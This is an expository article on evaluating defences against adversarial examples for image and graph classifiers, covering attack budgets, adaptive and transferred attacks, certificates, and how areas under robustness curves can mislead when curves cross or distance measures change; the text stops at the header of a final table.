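# Transferring adaptive attacks between defences, and how robustness-curve comparisons can mislead

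## Adversarial examples, attack budgets and kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Researchers showed in 2004 that such alterations could fool the simple classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute them for neural networks, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025). A defence is any change to a model, its training or its inputs that aims to keep the model's answers correct despite such alterations. Published defences have a poor record. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen that they re-tested.

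The best-known case is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave it to GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories, and computed for every pixel value whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would make the network's error larger. Then they moved every value by the same small amount in the harmful direction:

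x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the original image, J is the loss that training tries to reduce, and ∇ₓJ is its gradient, which measures how sensitive J is to each pixel value. In this example, ε is 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. A person still sees the same panda, but GoogLeNet's label changed to "gibbon", according to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

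Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect of such small changes to the arithmetic of weighted sums. Suppose one unit of a network adds up n inputs with weights of average size m. Shifting each input by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, moves the sum by εmn. The change to each pixel stays tiny, but the total grows with the number of pixels. With 100,000 inputs and weights averaging 0.01 in size, an ε of 0.007 moves the sum by 7.

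The 0.007 is a perturbation budget, the largest change to an input that the attacker may make. For images, the usual measure of distance is the largest change to any single pixel value (ℓ∞); others are the Euclidean distance (ℓ2) and the number of pixels changed (ℓ0). The budget is part of a threat model, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that without a threat model, the claim that a defence works is either impossible to refute or too easy to refute. For example, an attacker with no budget could replace the panda with a picture of a gibbon. They admit that pixel distances match real attackers badly, but argue that a model which fails even under these narrow conditions will almost certainly fail under realistic ones.

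Robust accuracy is the share of test cases that a model still classifies correctly under attack at a given budget. A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the budget, and researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it.

### Attacks on graphs

Much of the evidence on comparing defences comes from graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. In a citation network, each node is a paper and each edge is a citation. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) describes the usual encoding, in which a list of 0s and 1s for each paper marks which words occur in it, and a table of 0s and 1s, the adjacency matrix, marks which papers are linked by a citation. The task is to predict the topics of most papers from the known topics of a few.

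A graph neural network does this by mixing each node's description with those of its neighbours. In the most common design, the graph convolutional network or GCN, a layer computes H′ = σ(ÂHW). Each row of H describes one paper, and in the first layer that description is just the paper's words. Â is a rescaled adjacency matrix in which every paper also links to itself, so multiplying by it replaces a paper's row with a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows. W holds the learned weights, and σ usually sets negative numbers to zero. A typical GCN has two layers, so the topic it predicts for a paper depends only on papers up to two links away. Mixing helps because papers tend to cite others on the same topic, but it also means that a false citation adds the wrong words to the sum, and that an attacker can mislead the network about a paper without changing the paper itself.

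Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, tested an attack called Nettack on Cora-ML, a network of 2,810 papers and 7,981 links. Nettack picks one target paper and adds or deletes links; it may also add or remove words. The budget was the target's number of links plus two, so a paper with three links allowed five changes. A GCN classified 90% of the targets correctly on the clean graph and 1% after the attack. Adding links at random to papers on other topics, under the same budget, still left 61% correct, so most of the damage came from choosing the changes well. When Nettack could work only through five of the target's neighbours, 67% of the targets were still classified correctly. A quarter of the targets were the papers that the attackers' model classified most confidently and another quarter were those it only just got right,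 so the targets were not a random sample.

An evasion attack changes the graph after the model has been trained on the clean version, and the model's weights stay fixed. A poisoning attack changes the graph before training, so the model learns from the altered graph. Poisoning is a natural concern for citation networks because the papers to be classified are already in the graph during training. It is also harder to compute, because each candidate change leads to a differently trained model and the attacker faces one optimisation problem nested inside another. Zügner and colleagues simplified the problem by training a simplified GCN on the clean graph and choosing the changes that most damaged it. They then trained the real network on the altered graph, so the 1% figure is for a poisoning attack.

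Attack budgets for graphs depend on the attacker's aim. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, distinguish global attacks, which try to lower accuracy on the whole test set, from local attacks on a single node. They state the global budget as a share of all edges and the local budget as a share of the target node's edges. With a local budget of 70%, an attacker may flip seven edges for a node with ten neighbours.

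### Upper and lower bounds

Robustness evaluations aim to measure the true worst-case robust accuracy, the share of test cases for which no perturbation within the budget produces a wrong answer. An attack cannot establish this number because it searches for damaging perturbations and may miss them. A perturbation it finds proves that the defence fails on that input, but when it finds none, the measured robust accuracy counts the input as a success for the defence, even if a damaging perturbation exists. The measurement can therefore be too high but never too low, and the excess is called its slack.

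A certificate errs in the other direction. It is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction for a given input. Many methods compute a region large enough to contain every output that the model could produce within the budget, and then check that the correct label wins everywhere in the region. Usually the region is larger than it need be, so the check fails for some inputs that are in fact safe. Hence:

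certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, report all three numbers for a small network that reads handwritten digits. Each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network gets 73.87% of the digits right with no attack, and 60.78% under projected gradient descent (PGD), a strong standard attack that repeats the gradient step many times. An older certificate guaranteed 37.51%. The true accuracy under attack was 51.02%, so for nearly ten in every hundred digits, PGD missed a change that would have fooled the network. These accuracies are 100 minus the error rates in the paper's table, a conversion that *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) also makes.

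They got the exact figure by rewriting the network as a set of linear constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for each unit that might switch on or off within the budget. A solver then returns either an adversarial example or a proof that there is none. For this network, the whole test set took about ten hours on eight processors. But Carlini and colleagues note that exact verification is often infeasible even for networks of modest size, and that a proof covers only the particular inputs tested. On graphs, *AGNNCert* (2025) certifies predictions against arbitrary changes to nodes, edges and features, and *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) extends certificates to poisoning. In the latter, the setting that raises the certified number of changes also lowers ordinary accuracy. For most defences, then, people compare figures that come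 from attacks, and these figures can overstate robustness by an unknown amount.

### Access to the model and attention to the defence

The amount of slack depends partly on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack the attacker sees everything, including the architecture and the weights. In a black-box attack the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs, and grey-box attacks lie in between. Evaluators mostly assume white-box access, following Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public.

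*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that is constructed after the defence is complete, uses knowledge of the defence, and is limited only by the threat model. A non-adaptive attack does not take the defence into account. An attacker who knows the defence can still run a non-adaptive attack, and whether they use that knowledge can make an enormous difference. NIST nevertheless includes adaptive attacks in its definition of white-box attacks, which is understandable because full knowledge of a system includes knowledge of its defences.

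One of the defences that Carlini and Wagner (2017) studied in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* retrains a digit classifier with an extra category, "adversarial", for inputs that someone has tampered with. They first ran a strong gradient attack on the original, undefended network, whose weights they had in full, and the defended network flagged 98.5% of the results. When they ran the same algorithm on the defended network, it succeeded every time, and the average change to the image was only about 10% larger. An attacker who had the defended network's weights too, but still ran the attack on the undefended network, would fail 98.5% of the time despite having complete access, because the attack would ignore the defence.

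An attack can also be adaptive when the attacker has limited access. Carlini and Wagner describe an attacker who knows the type of detector but not its weights. This attacker trains a substitute with the same defence on separate data, attacks the substitute, and submits the resulting examples to the real system.

A transferred attack takes perturbed inputs built against one model, the surrogate, and applies them unchanged to another. Transfer works because different models often make the same mistakes. In research on graphs, the surrogate is typically an undefended GCN, and Mujkanovic and colleagues call the results of such attacks non-adaptive. But the surrogate can also be a rival defence, in which case the attack is adaptive only with respect to the defence it was built against.

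Carlini and colleagues call non-adaptive tests "of very limited utility", while Mujkanovic and colleagues grant them some relevance to security, because a real attacker seldom knows everything about the model and the data. The first view concerns the worst case, and the second concerns likely attackers. An attack gives only an upper bound on worst-case robustness, so surviving a transferred attack is little evidence that a defence is robust. If the transferred attack succeeds, however, it does show that the defence is vulnerable, because any damaging perturbation within the budget counts, wherever it came from.

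Transferred attacks can even cause more errors than direct ones. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on correctly labelled adversarial examples, a defence now known as adversarial training. Their one-step attack caused an error rate of 89.4% on the ordinary network and 17.9% on the adversarially trained one, even with full use of the latter's gradients. Examples built on the ordinary network and transferred to the adversarially trained one caused an error rate of 19.6%, which lowered the upper bound on its robust accuracy from 82.1% to 80.4%.

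This makes it risky to compare defences by the accuracy they retain. Using changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, Tjeng and colleagues also tested a larger and a smaller digit classifier that had gone through the same kind of robust training. Under PGD, the larger network kept 80.3% accuracy and the smaller 77.3%, a lead of three points. The true figures were about 75.8% and 74.2%. PGD had missed more adversarial examples on the larger network, which accounted for almost half of its lead. The older certificates gave 58.0% for the larger network and 65.0% for the smaller, reversing the ranking.

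In that comparison, both networks faced the same attack and their true robustness could be computed. Comparisons of defences usually lack the true values, and those that use adaptive attacks also lack a common attack, because each attack is designed for one particular defence by people who may have studied it well or badly. One response is to run every attack against every defence, which leaves the question of what a comparison of the results shows when the attacks differ in strength from defence to defence.

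## How a robustness curve and the area under it are computed

For any input there is a smallest change that makes the model get it wrong. Call the size of that change d*(x), the distance from input x to its nearest adversarial example. If the model already gets the unaltered input wrong, the distance is zero. An attacker with budget ε can succeed on exactly those inputs whose distance is at most ε, so the ideal robustness curve is the share of inputs whose distance is larger:

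ρ*(ε) = (number of inputs with d*(x) > ε) / (number of inputs)

The curve starts at the clean accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the model gets right with no attack, and it falls or stays level as the budget grows. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) instead plots one minus this accuracy, which is the share of inputs for which some permitted change produces a wrong answer. The paper also defines a margin curve, which counts the inputs whose prediction an attacker can change, whether or not the original prediction was right. Margin curves don't take clean accuracy into account, so a model that gives the same answer to every input has a perfect margin curve.

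The distances depend on how one measures the size of a change. Göpfert and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier, switching between the usual measures only stretches or compresses the curve. With a curved decision boundary, the curve's shape can change too. In one of their examples, the boundary is a parabola and every data point lies at Euclidean distance 1 from it, so robust accuracy drops from 100% to zero at a single budget. When distance is instead measured by the largest change to any coordinate, the same points fail at different budgets and the curve falls in steps.

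Nobody knows the minimum, d*(x), for a large network. An attack finds a successful change of size d(x), which is at least d*(x) and may be larger. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines the measured curve ρ(ε) by replacing d*(x) with d(x) in the formula above. The measured curve therefore lies on or above the ideal one at every budget, and the gap between them is the slack.

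### Two ways to find the distances

PGD is a fixed-budget attack, which searches within a given budget ε for the change that most increases the model's error. One run shows whether the attack succeeds on each input at that budget, which gives a single point on the curve. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, use binary search to estimate each image's distance, the smallest budget at which the attack works. If the attack works at a budget of 8, they try 4; if it fails at 4, they try 6, and so on. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a survey, describes the same procedure. The binary search relies on an attack that works at one budget also working at every larger one. This holds for an ideal attacker, because any change allowed under a smaller budget is also allowed under a larger one, but a real gradient search may succeed at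 6 and fail at 8.

Running the attack at several budgets and joining the points takes less computation. Scionis and colleagues do this for AutoAttack, a widely used package of four attacks that runs at one budget at a time. For each model, they choose nine budgets spread over the distances that other attacks have found, add the usual budget for that type of attack, and draw straight lines between the results.

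Minimum-norm attacks search directly for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify an input, so a single run over the test set gives a distance for every input, and those distances give the whole curve. One example is the algorithm in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (Woods, Chen and Teuscher, 2019). While the network classifies the input correctly, each step lowers the probability of the correct class. Once the network misclassifies the input, the steps shrink the change until the classification is correct again. The algorithm alternates this way for 450 steps and keeps the smallest change that caused a misclassification. Scionis and colleagues adapt a strong fixed-budget attack in a similar way, shrinking the budget after a success and enlarging it after a failure.

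Researchers usually report accuracy at one budget for fixed-budget attacks and the median distance for minimum-norm attacks. Both numbers can be read from the same curve. Dong and colleagues give both for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. Under an attack much like PGD, the median distance was 0.030 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy was 48.3% at a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. The curve therefore crosses 50% at a budget of 0.030 and is slightly below 50% at 0.031.

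### The envelope

Evaluators run several attacks because any one of them may fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the defence. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found that different implementations of the same attack can give significantly different results. For each image they then kept the smallest distance that any attack had found:

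d(x) = min over all attacks a of dₐ(x)

The curve drawn from these minima is an envelope, which Scionis and colleagues call the attack frontier. It is often lower than the curve of any single attack, because attacks fail on different images. Suppose that, at some budget, one attack fools a model on images 1 and 2 of five, and another fools it on images 3 and 4. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, but taking the minimum for each image leaves 20%. The right figure is 20%, because an attacker can use a different method on each image.

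On a graph this reasoning can fail. A global attack alters one graph, and all the model's predictions are based on that graph. If one altered graph fools the model on nodes 1 and 2 and another fools it on nodes 3 and 4, this doesn't show that any single graph fools it on all four. Combining the two sets of changes might exceed the budget. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023) explain in *Collective Robustness Certificates* that it might also be impossible, because the attack on some nodes may require an edge that the attack on others requires to be absent. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore take the worst case per budget, picking at each budget the one altered graph that does the most damage across the whole test set. In the example, this leaves 60%.

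Each point on a per-budget envelope is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because it comes from a graph that an attack actually produced. A minimum taken node by node would not correspond to any single such graph, so it could fall below the true value. This problem does not arise for local attacks, because the attacker may alter a separate copy of the graph for each target.

Certificates for graphs used to contain the same error, but it didn't make them invalid. They checked each node separately, which in effect let the attacker use a different graph for every node, so the lower bound was valid but very loose. When Schuchardt and colleagues required a single altered graph for all nodes, the average number of changes to node descriptions that they could certify on Citeseer, another citation network, rose from 7 to 351.

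Mujkanovic and colleagues also count every altered graph at all larger budgets, so their envelope never rises as the budget grows. Their attempts include graphs built to attack other defences.

### From the curve to the area

The area under a measured curve has a simple meaning, which becomes visible if one draws a separate curve for each input. The curve for input i is 1 as long as the budget is below its distance dᵢ, and 0 from then on. Up to a limit L, the area under it is a rectangle of height 1 whose width is dᵢ or L, whichever is smaller. The robustness curve is the average of these individual curves, so its area is the average of the rectangles:

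∫₀ᴸ ρ(ε) dε = (1/N) · Σᵢ min(dᵢ, L)

The area under the curve up to L is the average size of the smallest perturbation found for each of the N inputs, with any size above L counted as L.

If five inputs have distances 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the model gets the first one wrong without any attack, so clean accuracy is 80%. Robust accuracy stays at 80% until the budget reaches 1, and is then 60% up to 2, 40% up to 3 and 20% up to 4. For L = 4 the area is 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.0, which equals the average of the five distances. For L = 2.5 the last two distances count as 2.5 each, and the area is (0 + 1 + 2 + 2.5 + 2.5)/5 = 1.6.

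Slack affects the area in the same way. If the smallest change the attack found for the third input had been of size 4 instead of 2, the area for L = 4 would have been 2.4, even though the model would be no more robust. With L = 2.5, the same miss would have raised the area only from 1.6 to 1.7, because the cap removes most of the increase.

The identity is exact for a step curve and approximate when evaluators join a few measured points with straight lines. The counterpart for certified robustness is the average certified radius, the mean distance within which a proof guarantees that the model's prediction for an input won't change. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should stop using it.

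### Four versions of the area

Researchers have defined the area in several ways, under different names. The definitions differ in where the integral stops, whether they first subtract the accuracy of a simple baseline, and what they divide by. The last column of the table applies each formula to the five inputs above, assuming the baseline is right 20% of the time.

| Measure | Formula | Upper limit | Five inputs |
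|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-Robustness Area (ARA) | ∫₀ˢ (ρ(ε) − A₀) dε | S, the budget at which ρ falls to A₀, the accuracy of a naive classifier | 1.2 |
| Area Under the Accuracy Curve (AUAC) | (1/L) ∫₀ᴸ ρ(ε) dε | L, fixed in advance | 0.50 for L = 4; 0.64 for L = 2.5 |
| Relative Area Under the Curve (RAUC) | ∫₀ᴮ (ρ(b) − A₁) db, then rescaled | B, the budget at which ρ falls to A₁, the accuracy of a model that ignores the graph | 1.2 before rescaling |
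| Area Under the Robustness Evaluation Curve (AUREC) | ∫₀ᴱ ρ(ε) dε | E, the budget at which the envelope reaches zero | 2.0 |

Woods and colleagues introduced the ARA in 2019 to compare image classifiers without choosing a maximum budget. They integrate the curve up to the budget where the classifier does no better than a naive one, which is right 10% of the time on the ten categories of CIFAR-10. They compute the area from a list of distances, much as in the identity above. They test images until the network has classified 1,000 correctly, record the distance for each of those, and add a zero for every image it got wrong. At 70% clean accuracy, the list has about 1,429 entries.

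When accuracy falls in a roughly straight line, the ARA is close to the area of a triangle, which is half of S times the difference between clean and naive accuracy. Woods and colleagues measure distance as a root-mean-square change per pixel, on a scale where 1 is the change from a black image to a white one. An adversarially trained network from another group had a clean accuracy of 90.9% and lost its advantage over guessing at about 0.03. The triangle formula gives an ARA of 0.0121 for this network, and the full calculation gives 0.0124. Their own network had a clean accuracy of only 68.4% but kept its advantage over guessing until about 0.07, so its ARA was higher, at 0.0197, even though it was less accurate at small budgets.

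Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021) introduced the AUAC in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*. They objected that researchers tended to test a defence at one budget, often the one used in training. Dividing the area under the curve by the budget limit L gives the average robust accuracy over all budgets from zero to L, which lies between 0 and 1. They set L to either 16 or 30 levels per pixel, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, based on human vision. They judged that a change becomes visible beyond 16, and that a person no longer recognises what the picture shows beyond 30.

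Because each AUAC is divided by its perturbation limit, AUACs with different limits are hard to compare until each is multiplied by its limit. On CIFAR-10, an undefended network scored 8.8% up to 16 and 4.69% up to 30 under PGD. Both figures give an area of 1.41 levels, so the network's accuracy was almost zero beyond 16. SAT, a form of adversarial training proposed by Bouniot and colleagues, scored 51.93% and 35.12%. Its average distance was about 8.3 levels with the cap at 16 and 10.5 with the cap at 30, so some of its robustness was to perturbations large enough for people to see.

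Graphs have no obvious equivalent of a visible change. Mujkanovic and colleagues ran global attacks with budgets of up to 15% of all edges and found that accuracy kept falling at budgets too large to be reasonable. To decide where to stop the curve, they used a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network that classifies each paper by its words and ignores the citations. Its accuracy on clean data is well below that of a graph neural network, but changes to the edges can't affect it. Once an attack pushes a defence below the MLP's accuracy, the user would do better to ignore the graph, so the RAUC stops there. They rescale the area so that 0% stands for the MLP and 100% for perfect accuracy. The RAUC therefore measures how much of the advantage from using the graph remains under attack. For local attacks they use the ordinary area, because their attacks broke nearly every target within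 the largest budget they allowed, which was twice the target's number of edges.

Cinà and colleagues defined the AUREC in 2024 under another name, the Area Under the Security Evaluation Curve, and used it to grade attacks. On a given model, the attack with the smallest area is the strongest. To get a score between 0 and 1, they compare each attack with the envelope of all attacks and with a useless attack that never succeeds:

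score = (clean accuracy · E − area for this attack) / (clean accuracy · E − area for the envelope)

In the example with five inputs, the useless attack would leave an area of 0.8 · 4 = 3.2, and the envelope's area is 2.0. The attack that missed the best change to the third input had an area of 2.4, so its score is (3.2 − 2.4)/(3.2 − 2.0) = 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. The score compares an attack only with the other attacks tried, so the best can still score 1 if all of them miss the same weakness.

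Scionis and colleagues use the same area to rank defences. The ranking requires a common upper limit, so they use the largest distance their attacks found for any image on any model. No distance exceeds this limit, so by the identity each model's area is its average distance. They divide this area by that of a hypothetical model whose distance for each image is the largest that any of the compared defences achieves. The result, called the Defense Optimality Index, therefore depends on which defences are compared.

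### Budgets and clean accuracy in one number

All four areas let a researcher compare defences without relying on a single budget, which is useful because robustness curves can cross. The researcher has to choose and justify an upper limit only for the AUAC; the limits for the other three come from the measured results.

Many defences make a model less accurate on clean inputs, and this lowers the area too, because a clean input that the model gets wrong contributes nothing. If a defence in the five-input example made the model misclassify the clean input at distance 1, the area would fall by 0.2, and the distances of the other three correct inputs would have to grow by 1 in total to offset this. The fall is proportional to the distance lost, so misclassifying inputs that the model previously only just got right lowers the area very little.

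Bouniot and colleagues suggest using the area to choose the strength of the attacks in adversarial training, since training against stronger attacks improves accuracy at large attack budgets but lowers clean accuracy. When they doubled SAT's training budget from 4 to 8 levels, its AUAC, computed up to a budget of 16 with a minimum-norm attack, rose from 54.80% to 56.29% on CIFAR-10 but fell from 29.71% to 27.80% on CIFAR-100.

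Whether the area should reflect clean accuracy depends on the purpose of the comparison. Mujkanovic and colleagues regard the penalty for low clean accuracy as an advantage, because a robust defence is not useful if its clean accuracy is too low. Cinà and colleagues warn that areas from different models are not directly comparable, because the models start from different clean accuracies. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for models that learn to predict and control simulated robots, uses an area normalised for clean performance. This makes sense for measuring how much of its performance a model keeps under attack, but someone choosing a model to deploy will usually care about the absolute performance that remains.

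### Curves against attack effort

A robustness curve can also plot accuracy against attack effort, with the budget held fixed. Dong and colleagues measure effort by the number of steps an attack takes or, for attackers who can only submit inputs and read the outputs, the number of queries. They argue that a defence which falls to zero accuracy after 100 steps is more resistant than one which falls to zero after 10, even though both have a worst-case accuracy of zero. The curve shows how much effort an attack needs, which matters to a defender whose attackers have limited resources.

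It also helps to show whether an attack has run for enough steps. If accuracy is still falling at the last step, more steps would lower it further. A flat curve is harder to interpret. For example, Dong and colleagues tested a defence called random self-ensemble, which adds random noise inside the network and averages the predictions. With up to 20,000 queries and a budget of 8/255, one attack that estimated gradients from the outputs left 79.7% accuracy, because the noise made its estimates useless. Another query-based attack, which does not estimate gradients, left 48.6%, and a white-box attack that averaged out the noise left 23.5%.

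Every robustness curve over budgets depends on how much effort the attack is allowed. Dong and colleagues, for instance, allowed their repeated-step white-box attack 20 steps at each budget. This choice can affect how models compare, because extra steps lower some models' results much more than others'. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 pretrained image networks with PGD at one fixed perturbation budget. A correctly classified image survived if its true category still outscored the category that had been its closest rival before the attack. Between 10 and 200 steps, the survival rate fell from 60.1% to 8.4% for ViT-B/16, but by only two points for DINO ViT-S/16. It fell by at least 20 points for 17 of the 42 networks.

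The survival rate after 10 steps did not predict which networks these would be. Its rank correlation with the later loss was −0.006. A better indicator was how much further the 10-step attack had pushed the network towards a wrong answer than a single step had, relative to what the gradient alone would predict. Huang and colleagues call this quantity drift, and its rank correlation with the later loss was 0.811. The longer attack took 41 hours of GPU time for the whole set, against about two for the shorter one, so an evaluator may be able to run it on only some of the networks. The 11 networks with the highest drift were all among the 17 fragile ones, compared with five of the 11 picked by survival rate.

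## What the area under a robustness curve leaves out

Models with the same area under their robustness curves can behave very differently, even if every attack always found the smallest damaging change. The area under each measured curve would then be the model's true average distance, with any distance above the limit L counted as L.

Take two defences, A and B. Fooling A requires a change of size 2 on every input. Fooling B requires a change of only 0.5 on half of the inputs and a change of 4.5 on the other half. At a budget of 1, A keeps 100% accuracy and B keeps 50%. At a budget of 3, A has dropped to zero and B still has 50%. The areas depend on where the integral stops:

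| Upper limit L | Area for A | Area for B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25 |
| 3.5 | 2 | (0.5 + 3.5)/2 = 2 |
| 5 | 2 | (0.5 + 4.5)/2 = 2.5 |

Defence A has the larger area under its robustness curve when the upper budget limit is low, and defence B has the larger area when the limit is high. At a limit of 3.5 the areas are equal, even though the defences' accuracies differ by 50 points at every budget between 0.5 and 3.5.

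Choosing L amounts to guessing how attackers' budgets are distributed, because the area divided by L is the expected accuracy when the budget is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and L. If budgets instead have probability density p(ε), the expected accuracy is ∫ρ(ε)p(ε)dε. Suppose 90% of attackers have a budget of 1 and 10% have a budget of 3. A's expected accuracy is then 90% and B's is 50%. If the proportions are reversed, A's drops to 10% and B's is still 50%.

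### Curves that cross

Two robustness curves can cross any number of times, as Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) prove in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*. For any two finite sets of budgets with no budget in common, they construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second.

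The data are points on a line, with negative examples on the left, positive examples on the right and a wide gap between them. One classifier has its boundary at the left edge of the gap and the other at the right edge, so both classify every point correctly. The gap is at least as wide as the largest attack budget, so an attacker can fool the left-edge classifier only on negative examples and the right-edge classifier only on positive ones. The designer of the dataset can therefore shape each curve separately by choosing how many points to put at each distance from the corresponding boundary.

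For example, put the boundaries at 0 and 4. Place two negative examples at −1.5 and two at −3.5, then one positive example at 4.5 and two at 6.5. The number of points out of seven that each classifier still gets right is:

| Budget | Left-edge classifier | Right-edge classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |

The lead switches between the two classifiers three times. Up to a limit of 4, the area is 3.14 for the left-edge classifier and 3.07 for the right-edge one, and the right-edge classifier doesn't have the larger area at any lower limit. Someone who saw only the areas would conclude that the left-edge classifier is slightly more robust, which is wrong at half of the budgets in the table.

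The proof shows only that crossings are possible, but Risse and colleagues also found them among real networks. They compared four ways of training a small network to be robust on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training came first at a budget of 1/255, with 62% robust accuracy, third at 4/255 with 32%, and last at 8/255 with 8%. A method that trains on a robust version of the loss had 57%, 43% and 27% at the same budgets. Researchers commonly used budgets in this range, and 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one budget.

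In July 2026 Scionis and colleagues published a larger comparison, covering 20 defences for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, with 1,000 test images for each. They measured the size of a change using ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, already described, and ℓ1, the sum of the changes to all pixel values. To see how much rankings depend on the budget, they ranked the defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞, all 10 ImageNet defences moved by at least two.

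Changes in rank can exaggerate changes in robustness when many defences are close together. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, three of the CIFAR-10 defences had accuracies between 70.1% and 70.4%, so a tiny change in accuracy could reorder them. Some changes in rank involved much larger differences, however. At the same budget, a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks had 70.3% accuracy, while one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together had only 58.9%. The order reversed at larger budgets, and the area under the second network's whole curve was 1.5% larger. Comparing only the areas would hide the 11-point difference at the budget that most researchers report.

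### Where to stop

When curves cross, the upper limit can decide which defence has the larger area, so it needs a justification. Risse and colleagues suggest considering how far apart images from different categories are. In the CIFAR-10 images they examined, the closest such pair differs by 0.27 under ℓ∞, or about 69 of the 255 brightness levels. In a collection of German traffic signs, the closest pair differs by only 0.07, or about 18 levels. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it differs by 0.88. An attacker whose budget matches the distance for a dataset can turn one genuine image into another from a different category, and no classifier should be robust to that.

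The conflict begins at half the distance between the two images, because an image midway between them is within reach of both, and any label the classifier gives it will be wrong for at least one. Half the distance is about 34 levels for CIFAR-10 and 9 for the traffic signs. Bouniot and colleagues chose limits of 16 and 30 levels for their area. Both are below the CIFAR-10 figure, but even 16 would be too high for the traffic signs. The figures of 34 and 9 come from the closest pair in each collection, so most images could tolerate larger changes.

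It is harder to tell when a change to a graph has altered the right answer, because nobody can look at a citation network and see that a paper's topic has changed. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) got around this by generating artificial graphs of 1,000 nodes in two classes, with links about four times as likely within a class as between classes. They knew the rules that produced each graph, so they could calculate the most likely class of any node before and after an attack.

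In graphs where the best possible classifier was right 68.4% of the time using the nodes' descriptions alone and 91.7% using the links as well, adding three links from a test node to nodes of the other class changed its most likely class in 46.8% of cases. With a budget of the node's original number of links plus two, as used to test Nettack, this rose to 99.4%. A model that keeps its original answer after such a change is probably wrong, but an ordinary robustness curve counts that answer as correct. Gosch and colleagues call keeping the original answer in these cases over-robustness.

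They estimated how much over-robustness inflates the usual measurements. For each node, they divided the number of changes the prediction withstood by the node's number of links, and then averaged the results. This is essentially the area under a curve for local attacks with relative budgets. In graphs with less informative descriptions, 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness under a deliberately weak attack lay beyond the point where the most likely class had changed. Under Nettack, the figure was 11.4%. With strong attacks, excluding over-robustness from the measurement changed the models' ranking little.

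So with perfect attacks, over-robustness might distort the size of the areas more than their order. It is still a reason for caution about areas that extend to large local budgets, such as those of Mujkanovic and colleagues, which run to 200% of the target's links. In the artificial graphs where links mattered, a node's most likely class changed, on average, within a budget of 100%, which is as many link changes as the node has links. Nobody knows what budget would change the most likely class in a real citation network.

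### The choice of distance

Which of two classifiers has the larger area can also depend on the distance measure used for input changes, even when both classifiers are linear. Changing this distance measure only stretches or compresses a linear classifier's curve, but the factor depends on the classifier's weights, so it can differ between the two.

Consider two data points, (1.2, 0.8) in one class and (−1.2, −0.8) in the other. One classifier uses only the sign of the first coordinate. To fool it, an attacker must change that coordinate by 1.2, a distance of 1.2 under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The other classifier uses the sign of the sum of the coordinates. An attacker can fool it by changing each coordinate by 1, a distance of 1 under ℓ∞ and 1.41 under ℓ2. So the one-coordinate classifier is more robust under ℓ∞, and the sum classifier is more robust under ℓ2. Switching from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 stretches the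 sum classifier's curve by √2. With n equal weights the factor is √n, or about 55 for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image.

The effect is just as clear in trained networks. The table gives the ranks, by area under the whole curve, of six of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences in the study by Scionis and colleagues. The two marked "ResNet-18" have the same architecture and come from the same research group.

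| Trained against | Rank under ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
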